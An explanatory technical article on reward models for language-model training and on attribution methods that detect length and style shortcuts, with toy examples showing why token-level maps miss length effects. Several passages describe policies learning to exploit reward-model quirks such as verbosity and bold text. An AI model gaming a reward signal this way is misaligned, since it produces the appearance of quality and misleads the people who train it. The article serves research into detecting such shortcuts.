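# Attribution methods for reward models and the detection of length and style shortcuts

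## What a reward model computes, and what counts as a shortcut

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train a language model, or to pick the best of several answers a language model has written. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is a well-known early example of this approach. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues still call the approach popular in *One Bias After Another* (2026).

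A language model trained on a reward model's score tends to learn whatever raises that score. If longer or more heavily formatted answers score higher, the language model will drift towards them whether or not they are better. Researchers use attribution methods to find out what a score depends on. Judging these methods requires knowing how the reward model computes the score and which kinds of dependence would be faults.

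### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to one prompt, and an annotator has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. Each ranking gives a preference for every pair of responses in it, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. A model of the data should be probabilistic because the labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

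The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge picks item i over item j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, and divide numerator and denominator by the numerator. What remains is

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The difference in reward is therefore the log odds of the preference. A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88.

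To train the model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected response's reward is higher by 2. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls "logistic regression on reward differences". Each pair records only which response the annotator chose, not why, so the model can lower the loss by using any property that helps distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

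The network itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped. Developers remove the layer that turns internal states into predictions of the next word and put a reward head in its place. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard code: run the prompt and response through the model, take the hidden state at the last real token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and apply one linear layer to it. In symbols,

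r = w·h + b.

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines. The vector w holds one learned weight for each of those numbers, and b is a constant. A model of this kind reads from left to right, so only the last token's state can contain information from the whole response. Anything that affects the score, such as a false date or the number of paragraphs, must do so through h at that position. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, b cancels, and the difference in reward is w·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

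Some reward models don't fit the formula. ArmoRM, another open model that Nadaf covers, has 19 outputs for different objectives and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning and use a different loss.

### How developers use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training is called the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

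average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting model π₀, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy assigns each response its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.5 and two responses are equally likely under π₀ but differ in reward by one point, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7.4 times as often, so a modest quirk in the reward can greatly change what the policy produces.

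Best-of-n sampling requires no further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of the output from the original policy, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit unless β imposes one.

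### Only differences within a prompt carry meaning

If a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt the scores 3.2 and 1.2, the difference is 2 and the preference probability is 0.88. Scores of 103.2 and 101.2 give the same difference, probability and loss. More generally, adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt x leaves the training loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine C(x). Doubling the scores to 6.4 and 2.4, however, raises the probability to 0.98 and changes the loss.

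Adding C(x) to the score also doesn't change the results of using it. In best-of-n sampling, all candidates answer the same prompt, so the same one wins. In reinforcement learning, adding C(x) multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

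Practitioners have to work around this freedom. Before reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has a different C(x). They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

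Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, point out that a reward has no clear meaning outside a comparison, while most explanation techniques assume that an output can be interpreted by itself. An attribution method that explains why a response scored 3.2 will partly be explaining an arbitrary offset. Explaining why the response scored 2 points more than another response to the same prompt avoids this problem, because the offset cancels out.

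### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preference labels in the training data but is not what makes a response good. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, make this precise by splitting the features of a prompt and response into two separate groups. The first group contains the traits people want, which alone determine the true reward. The second contains spurious attributes, such as verbosity, tone or agreement with the user, that correlate with the chosen responses in the training set. A reward model that has learned the spurious attributes ranks pairs well as long as that correlation holds. Its accuracy falls sharply on data where the wanted traits are distributed as before but the spurious ones no longer correlate with the choice.

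Training can teach a reward model to use length as a shortcut. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of a dataset's pairs. A model that used only which response was longer could score that response 0.41 higher, the log odds of 60 to 40, and reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. The gain is small, but it is available from the first step of training and requires no understanding of the prompt. However, a dataset can contain a shortcut that the trained model barely uses, which is one reason people need attribution.

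*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model called FsfairX scores two answers on why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" scores −3.0312, and a short, correct one scores −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer's preference probability is only 0.504, so whatever it had in its favour did little more than cancel the falsehood. The scores don't show what that was, because the answers differ in length, bold text and paragraphing, and the wrong one opens with "Sure!".

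Some style features are simple to measure. Shinoda and colleagues count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measure the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. Other possible shortcuts, such as a confident or flattering tone, need a human or another model to detect them.

### Three claims about length

To call a reward model biased towards length may mean any of the following:

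1. The score correlates with length: across some set of responses, the longer ones get higher rewards.
2. A change in length alone changes the score: make a response longer, keep everything else as it was, and the reward moves.
3. A policy that trains on the score starts to write longer answers.

Writers often don't distinguish reward models that favour long answers from policies whose answers grow longer during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, uses "verbosity bias" for both.

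A reward model's scores can rise with length even when the model doesn't reward length itself. For example, a hypothetical reward model might give 0.5 for each correct fact and ignore everything else. An answer with three facts in 60 words would score 1.5, and one with five facts in 100 words would score 2.5. Padding the 60-word answer to 100 words without adding facts would leave its score at 1.5. A policy trained on this score would probably still write longer answers, because more facts take more words.

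Suppose a second model gives 0.5 points per correct fact plus 0.01 per word, and it scores a set of answers in which those with fewer correct facts are longer. An answer with five correct facts in 100 words scores 3.5, and so does an answer with three in 200 words. Length and score are uncorrelated in this set, even though 50 words of padding would add half a point to either answer.

The free amount C(x) further weakens the correlation as evidence. If a reward model gives higher scores to every answer on prompts that call for long answers, a plot that pools many prompts will slope upwards even when length makes no difference within any of them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that reward models often score longer answers higher, but that observation alone does not establish the effect of length.

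An increase in the length of the policy's answers is even weaker evidence about the reward model, because it also depends on the starting policy, β and the training algorithm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers grew longer under a written scoring checklist, without a preference-trained reward model. About 90% of the checklist's weight went to items that require something to be present, and every such item encourages the policy to add text. Conversely, a high enough β can keep a policy's answers at their original length even if the reward model rewards every additional word.

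### When length deserves credit

A reward model is not necessarily at fault when a change in length moves its score, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. Pasting the same text three times makes an answer three times as long but adds no information. They assume that the two components simply add up, and they wrote about language models that act as judges, not reward models. But the distinction also applies to reward models, where the fault is rewarding length that adds no information.

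*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for detail. Bu et al. (2025) conclude in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that length should affect the reward differently depending on the query.

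Fein and colleagues therefore require only that length make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer stays fixed, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer above a right one. This standard works for school mathematics, where they apply it, because a solution can grow longer without becoming more or less correct, though one could object that a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions. The standard is harder to apply to a request for career advice, which has no answer key to separate padding from substance. Length is only partly a sign of content in such cases, so the clean split that Ye and colleagues assume between wanted and spurious features does not hold. Formatting raises the same difficulty, since numbered steps help someone follow a recipe but do nothing for a one-word answer.

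### What an attribution can point to

An attribution divides a model's output, or a change in it, among possible sources. For a reward model, the natural quantity to divide is the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, or between a response and an edited version of it. Methods differ in which sources they divide it among.

Many attribution methods assign each token a share of the reward model's score. In the answer about autumn leaves, such a method might give a large share to "Sure!" or to the asterisks that mark bold text. The result is easy to read because one can colour each token by its share.

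Length, tone and much of formatting are properties of the whole response rather than of any single word. To test one of these attributes, a method can change it and record how the reward changes. Jiang and colleagues, for example, have a language model rewrite a response in a pair to change one of 15 attributes, including verbosity, and check whether the reward model's ranking of the pair flips. It is difficult to change only the intended attribute. If a longer version also adds a fact, the change in reward could be due to either length or content.

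Attribution methods can also assign shares of the reward to the network's layers, individual neurons or directions in its hidden state. The reward head is linear, so these shares can be computed exactly. Each layer adds a vector to the final h, and the dot product of w with that vector is the layer's contribution in units of reward. Nadaf warns against reading this contribution as a cause, because a layer's output also feeds the layers after it. Removing the layer may therefore change the reward by a quite different amount.

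## Assigning the reward score to individual tokens

A reward model gives a 200-token response a single score, which can be divided among the tokens in infinitely many ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, therefore treat attribution as a problem that needs extra conditions to have an answer. Completeness requires the tokens' shares to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the model's output on a neutral input called the baseline. Sensitivity requires a token's share to be nonzero if the token changes the output and zero if it doesn't affect the output. Methods satisfy different conditions, so two of them can divide the same reward differently even when both are implemented correctly.

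Two toy reward models help show where the methods give different results. The first gives 1 point to an answer that contains both words of "New York" and nothing for either word alone. The second gives 1 point to an answer that names the right city at least once, and we apply it to an answer that names the city twice. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the first and second word or mention, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise, the two rewards are x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which both equal 1 for the full answer.

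### Gradients

A language model first turns each token i into a list of numbers called an embedding, eᵢ. The gradient of the reward with respect to that embedding, ∂r/∂eᵢ, is the rate at which the reward changes with each of those numbers. One forward and one backward pass compute the gradients for all tokens at once.

A gradient has as many entries as the embedding, so the user has to reduce it to one score per token. The size of the gradient is always positive and hides whether a token raises or lowers the reward. Gradient times input keeps the sign:

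aᵢ = eᵢ · ∂r/∂eᵢ.

The dot product of the gradient and a token's embedding estimates how much the reward would fall if the embedding moved to zero. The estimate is exact only if the reward is a linear function of the embeddings. In the "New York" model, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1. Each word is credited with 1, so the credits add up to 2 although the reward is 1. In the second model, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0, so neither mention of the city gets any credit. Wang and colleagues use the term saturation for cases like this, where the gradient is close to zero for features the model depends on heavily.

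### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input. With a baseline ê and a straight path, the share of token i is

aᵢ = (eᵢ − êᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂eᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at the point ê + t(e − ê).

The shares add up to r(e) − r(ê) because the integral of a slope equals the total rise. Software replaces the integral with an average over points on the path, so the sum is only approximately right. A large gap between the sum and r(e) − r(ê) is a sign of too few points. In the toy models, x₁ and x₂ both equal t along the path. The gradient is t in the first model and 1 − t in the second. Both integrate to ½, so each word gets half a point in both models.

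The user has to choose a baseline, and the shares explain only the difference from that baseline. The usual default is a vector of zeros. In an image, zeros mean black, and Wang and colleagues note that the method then fails to highlight black objects. In text, a zero vector doesn't correspond to any token. A baseline of padding tokens uses real tokens, but a reward model isn't trained on responses made of padding, so its score for one is close to arbitrary. Averaging the results over several baselines makes them less dependent on any single baseline but takes more computation.

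The attribution also depends on the path. If a path first raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then x₂, "New" gets 0 and "York" gets the whole point. That division is also complete. A straight path treats interchangeable tokens alike, which is a good reason to prefer it, but its intermediate points are blends of embeddings that no text could produce, and the attribution depends partly on how the model behaves at those points.

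### Removal, LIME and Shapley values

The most direct method is to remove a token, score the response again, and record the drop in reward. This needs one extra pass per token and no access to the model's internals. The method fails on the toy models in the same way as gradient times input. Removing either word of "New York" lowers the reward by 1 point, so the shares total 2. Removing either mention of the repeated city doesn't change the reward.

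Deleting a token shortens the response and shifts everything after it, while substituting another token keeps the length but adds foreign material. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the edit damaged the input. This is a problem for reward models, which may well penalize broken grammar. Deleting "not" changes a sentence's meaning and deleting "the" leaves a grammatical error, but the reward could fall in both cases. Removing a whole sentence does less damage of this kind but gives coarser attributions.

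LIME removes many random subsets of tokens and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if token i stays and 0 if it goes, and φᵢ is the token's share. The user decides how many subsets to try, how to weight them, and how strongly to favour formulas with few non-zero terms. With all four subsets weighted equally, both toy models give ½ to each word. The fitted formula predicts a reward of 0.75 for the full "New York" answer and 1.25 for the answer with the repeated city, when the true reward is 1 in both cases. A linear formula can't represent words that interact, and LIME doesn't force it to match the response the user wants explained.

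Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty response one at a time and crediting each token with the change it makes. The Shapley value is a token's average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over all sets S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the reward when only the tokens in S remain. "New" adds 0 to the reward when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is ½. The values always add up to the difference in reward between the full response and the empty one. SHAP, the best-known software for computing these values, can obtain them from LIME's regression with one particular set of weights.

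Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of tokens, which means about a million scores for 20 tokens and over 10³⁰ for 100. In practice, people sample subsets or use units larger than tokens. *SCAR* (2025), for example, computes Shapley values for segments of text, and ten segments have only 1,024 subsets. Most subsets of a long response are incoherent, so Shapley values depend even more than single removals on how the reward model scores incoherent text.

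### Dividing a difference instead of a score

Both toy models have a natural zero, but a reward model's scores contain the arbitrary offset C(x). Gradients and removals within the response are unaffected, because the prompt stays fixed and C(x) cancels. The offset changes the results of methods that divide the raw score among tokens. Suppose a response scores 2 and a token has a weight of 0.1, so its share is 0.2. Subtracting 5 from the score of every answer to that prompt changes the share to −0.3, although the model still prefers the same answers. Attributions to the prompt's own tokens are also unreliable, because C(x) depends on those tokens.

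Another reason to divide the difference between two scores among the tokens, rather than each score separately, is that the difference can be much smaller than the scores. The two answers about autumn leaves each scored about −3, so a map of either score has to distribute about −3 among the tokens, even though the answers' scores differed by only 0.0156.

Write D = r(x, A) − r(x, B) for the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The model reads the two responses separately, so tokens in A keep the attributions they would have for r(x, A), and tokens in B get theirs with the sign reversed. With integrated gradients and baselines A₀ and B₀, the shares add up to

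D − [ r(x, A₀) − r(x, B₀) ].

If A and B have the same number of tokens, they can share a baseline, and the bracketed term is zero. Otherwise, each baseline is usually as long as its own response, and no token accounts for the difference between the baselines. This is one way a token map can miss an effect of length. If B is A with one word replaced, B itself can be the baseline, and the shares then add up to D.

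### The first maps of learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They trained networks to predict the reward in simple games from images, not text. They used the games' true rewards rather than human preferences for training, so noisy labels can't explain the faults they found.

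One game was an 11 × 11 grid in which an agent earns 1 point for moving onto a goal block. The block sits in the top left or bottom right corner at random, and the network receives an image from before the move and one from after it. The game's code uses the earlier image to find the goal. But the network's gradient was far larger for the pixels of the later image, which suggested that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

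Michaud and colleagues tested this guess with hand-made images. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals on the grid and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was a large negative number, so the network seems to have subtracted reward for visible goals. The saliency map had shown which image mattered, but the researchers needed the hand-made images to establish the rule.

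For Atari games, where the relevant objects cover many pixels, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and measured the change in predicted reward. The prediction changed most when they blurred the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame that the network receives, so the network can use the change in those pixels to predict the reward. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this. When the researchers removed the score display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became far noisier.

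They also tried integrated gradients, DeepLift (a related method that compares activations with those on a baseline) and Shapley values, and report that these performed poorly in their setting. They judged this on small image networks and gave no score, so the result tells us little about language models. It does suggest, though, that a method can satisfy desirable conditions such as completeness and still produce maps that people can't use.

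Correctly identifying a fault in the reward network also did not predict how well the policy would perform. In a second grid with goals in both corners, the faulty network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else. These values were wrong, but they ranked good moves above bad ones, so a policy trained on them earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the correct values. Michaud and colleagues explain that this would no longer hold if the grid contained an object that deletes all goals when the agent touches it, because the network would reward the agent for touching it.

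### Token attributions as training rewards

Several later papers compute token attributions for language reward models and use the attributions to train a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward arrives only after the last token, so the algorithm has to determine which of several hundred tokens contributed to it. Spreading the reward over the response should make this easier.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spread it using attention weights. In each attention layer of a language model, the new state at a position is a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it can see. Chan and colleagues take the weights that the last token's position gives to the others in the final layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescale them so that the weights α on the response add up to 1.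 Token i then receives

β · αᵢ · r,

and the remaining (1 − β) · r arrives at the end as usual. Here β sets how much of the reward to spread and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The weights cost almost nothing because the reward model has already computed most of what is needed, and Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training.

*SCAR* calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance, and they can mislead. Each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight has no effect on the reward if the reward head doesn't use that vector. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't separate a token that lowered the reward from one that raised it. By the final layer, the state at each position already contains information from earlier tokens, so the credit for a wrong number may go to the comma after it.

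Koo and colleagues used LIME and SHAP scores instead. They passed the scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiplied the shares by the reward. They then compared the trained policies with the starting model, using a language model as judge and correcting for length:

| Reward signal | Win rate, HH-RLHF helpfulness data | Win rate, UltraFeedback data |
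|---|---|---|
| Single reward at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention weights | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |

SHAP beat attention on the first dataset and came last on the second, but the two experiments also used different models. A search over ways of combining the signals found a mixture of SHAP and LIME that reached 56.3% and 64.8%. In an example that Koo and colleagues examined, almost every version still gave a lot of weight to the token that ends the response. They suspect this is because the reward model is trained through that token.

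Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, started from removal. They worked with process reward models and defined a token's influence as the drop in its step's score when a "null" token takes its place. To avoid one pass per token, they approximated it by

Iᵢ ≈ (eᵢ − e_null) · ∂r/∂eᵢ,

which is gradient times input with the null token's embedding in place of zero. They tried four null tokens on a 7-billion-parameter maths model and compared the trained policies' average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The padding token gave 53.8%, the average of all embeddings 52.5%, a vector of zeros 51.4%, and the token that marks the end of a turn 50.3%. Wu and colleagues' explanation for the last result is that an end-of-turn token is itself evidence about whether the response is complete, so inserting it adds information instead of removing some.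 Training without any process reward gave 48.0%. The choice of null token was thus worth 3.5 points, in a method whose best version gained 5.8.

### Why a better policy does not validate the map

Wu and colleagues' own experiments show that such gains are not evidence that the attributions are faithful, meaning that they match what actually changes the reward. Their standard version uses only the size of each token's influence, so in a step with a positive score, a token that lowered the score gets the same bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. A version that keeps the sign is closer to what the attribution measured, but it reached only 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms may be out of balance within a step.

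A mathematical guarantee in this literature also provides no evidence that an attribution map is good. Chan and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal for their spread-out reward is also optimal for the original one. For a finished response, the token rewards add up to βr and the reward at the end is (1 − β)r, so the total is r. This holds for any weights that add up to 1, including random ones. Koo and colleagues give a similar proof for all attributions of the additive form above. The guarantee means only that a bad map won't change which policy is best.

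Some of the gain comes from more frequent rewards alone. When Wu and colleagues gave every token its step's score, without attributing anything to individual tokens, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 50.6%. One could isolate the map's contribution by shuffling the weights among the tokens and training again.

Training on a faithful attribution map can make a policy worse. If a reward model overvalues bold text, a faithful map will credit the asterisks, and the policy will learn more quickly to produce them. An unfaithful map that happened to credit correct statements instead would train a better policy, but it would not reveal the shortcut.

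### Removing and altering whole spans

Units larger than tokens avoid some of these difficulties and let researchers compare removing text with changing it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested both on reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. These models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not on preference pairs, so the results may not carry over to reward models for chat.

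Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how much the score changed when they removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the score least. Leaving only the final answer changed it most, and removing the second half often changed it more than removing the first.

These changes in raw scores need not affect which solution ranks highest, so Xu and colleagues also checked the rankings, which changed least when they removed the question. They then used a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without selection and 66.5% with selection on the full input. It was 65.5% when they removed the first half of each solution and 66.1% when they removed the question, so most of the gain from selection remained without the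 question.

Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the scores more than removing the questions did. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Both results show that the scores depended at least partly on the question.

The likely explanation is redundancy, as in the toy model with the repeated city. A written solution usually restates the numbers it uses, so removing the question changes the score little, while a wrong number creates a contradiction that the model can detect. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent rather than whether the reasoning is right. Their results are better evidence that the models check consistency than that they don't check reasoning, since comparing a solution's numbers with the question's is part of checking the reasoning.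 A removal test therefore measures only one of at least two ways in which the question can be important.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Because reward models read from left to right, one can also apply the reward head at every position and get a score for every prefix of the response. The share of token k is the change in score when that token arrives:

dₖ = r(x, y₁…yₖ) − r(x, y₁…yₖ₋₁).

If an empty response counts as 0, the tokens' shares add up exactly to the final reward. A single pass through the network is enough to compute them all, without deleting or replacing any tokens.

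An ordinary reward model's scores at intermediate tokens are mostly noise, because the training loss uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how often the scores halfway through two responses ranked the preferred one higher. Seven reward models with standard training did this 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the last token, the same models were right 84% to 94% of the time.

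Nikulkov addresses this by adding two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls every prefix score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. Both penalties use squared differences, and the mean is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, so a prefix score should approach the average final reward over the response's possible continuations. In the largest model (32 billion parameters), accuracy halfway through the response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy at the last token barely changed.

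Nikulkov illustrates the method with the question "What is the capital of Italy?". The one-word answer "Rome" gets the highest final reward. In "It is Rome", the score falls during the first two words and rises sharply at "Rome". In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it falls after "Rome" and partly recovers once the nickname turns out to be right. The score falls and ends lower for "Rome, GA", a town in the US state of Georgia, and for "Rome, also known as The City of Love". For this prompt, the model appears to lower the score for extra words even when they are true. However, this is a single example, and one would expect a short answer to score best on a question that needs only one word.

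The shares are easy to misread because they measure changes in a forecast. If "York" nearly always follows "New" in the training data, most of the credit for "New York" will go to "New". If an answer names the right city twice, the first mention will get most of the credit. A token can also lose points for making a low-scoring continuation likely, even if that continuation never appears. Nikulkov found that the score often jumps at the token that ends the response, since until then the answer could still get better or worse.

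Prefix scores have passed one external test, ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematical data, scored 44.9 out of 100, but only 24.7 when Nikulkov applied the attention method of Chan and colleagues to it. The model evidently had information about where the errors were that its attention weights didn't reveal. However, the benchmark measures agreement with human judgements of correctness, so a map that accurately showed a reward model's preference for bold text would score badly.

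The prefix scores aren't exact averages. Nikulkov found that the remaining errors correlate with the scores themselves, which wouldn't happen if the model made full use of the text so far. The method also requires training a new reward model, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to inspect an existing one. The new model may match the old one's accuracy but depend on different shortcuts.

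## Why token-level attribution can miss a preference for length

A preference for length is hard to find in a token map because no particular token is responsible for it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every token in the response and 0.5 if one of the tokens states the correct answer. Response A has 100 tokens, including the correct answer, so it scores 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Response B has 300 tokens and lacks the answer, so it scores 3.0. B wins by 1.5 points, a preference probability of about 0.82, because its extra length adds 2 points and the missing answer loses it only 0.5.

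### Deletion and replacement

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes removal methods by how they withhold information from the model and how they turn the resulting outputs into attribution scores. In this example, only the way they withhold information matters.

Deleting an ordinary token lowers the reward by 0.01, and deleting the answer token lowers it by 0.51. These shares add up to exactly 1.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so they account for the whole reward. But if the darkest colour on the map stands for 0.51, an ordinary token is shaded at only 2% of full intensity. A's map will look like one dark word on a white page, although the other 99 tokens together contribute 0.99, nearly twice as much as the answer.

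Replacing a token with a neutral one, as in the null-token method of Wu and colleagues, keeps the number of tokens the same, so ordinary tokens now get exactly 0 and the answer token gets 0.5. B's map is blank. Anyone comparing the maps would expect A's reward to be 0.5 higher than B's, even though B has the higher reward.

Shapley values can come out either way, depending on what happens to absent tokens. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify rows of a table, omits absent fields from the text. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), a method for explaining generated text, puts padding tokens in their place. Applied to the example, these two rules give the following results:

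| Method | Ordinary token | Answer token | Total for A | Total for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| Replacement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values, absent tokens deleted | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| Shapley values, absent tokens replaced | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

LIME gives the same shares as Shapley values here. When it replaces tokens, the length term ends up in the constant φ₀ of its fitted formula. Users rarely look at this constant, which is 1.0 for A and 3.0 for B, but the difference of 2.0 equals the effect of length.

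Researchers have good reasons to replace tokens rather than delete them. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends replacement for text classifiers because deletion disturbs the rest of the text more. In one example, deleting the word "is" raised the attention between two of the remaining tokens to 0.12, while replacing it with the "unknown" token raised it only to 0.08, since the other tokens kept their positions. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested LIME on classifiers that used specific words as shortcuts, and found that deletion located those words less precisely on average than replacement. Replacement is therefore the better choice for finding a suspicious word, but it completely hides any effect of length because it leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

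Single deletions can also fail if the reward doesn't rise steadily with length. Suppose the model instead gives 2 points to any response with more than 200 tokens. B still wins by 1.5, but deleting one of its 300 tokens leaves 299, so the reward doesn't change and every token gets 0. Shapley values with deletion divide the 2 points equally, at about 0.007 per token. As with the repeated city name, deleting one token only measures whether that token is necessary in the full text, a point that *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) also makes.

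### Gradients and the baseline

A small change in a token's embedding doesn't alter the number of tokens, so the gradient of the length term is zero everywhere.

Integrated gradients also assigns nothing to the length term if the baseline has as many tokens as the response, because the term is then constant along the path. A's baseline scores 1.0, so the shares for A add up to 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, all on the answer token. B's baseline scores 3.0, so its shares add up to 0. Both results satisfy completeness, but neither includes the 2-point difference between the baselines that makes B score higher.

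A response of 300 padding tokens is not empty to a model that counts tokens, although *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, suggests that the baseline can be an empty sentence "such as padding tokens". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, calls for a baseline with a "complete absence of signal", and B's baseline doesn't meet that condition.

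Real models can also respond to the length of a supposedly neutral baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a language model's output on inputs made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens, and the effect of length differed between the two. With mask tokens, which stand for hidden words in pretraining, the output was 1.36 for one token, 0.48 for ten and 0.07 for 100. With padding tokens, it fell from 1.40 for one token to 0.69 for 50, then rose to 1.12 for 100.

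Scoring the baselines of two responses to the same prompt is a check on reward models that takes little compute. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the arbitrary offset and shows how much of the reward gap between the responses the token map leaves out. A large difference can indicate length bias but doesn't measure it, because scores for padding are unreliable.

### Where a real model could get length from

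A real reward model has no explicit counter, so length can influence the score only if the last token's hidden state contains information about it.

One possible source of length information is positional encoding, which most transformers add to the embeddings or build into attention to represent token order. But a left-to-right model can compute positions without it. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) constructs an attention head that attends equally to all tokens so far. The marker at the start of the text contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, so the average at position t is 1/t. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) finds that trained left-to-right models without positional encoding contain information about absolute position, and conjectures that they get it by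 estimating how many tokens precede the current one.

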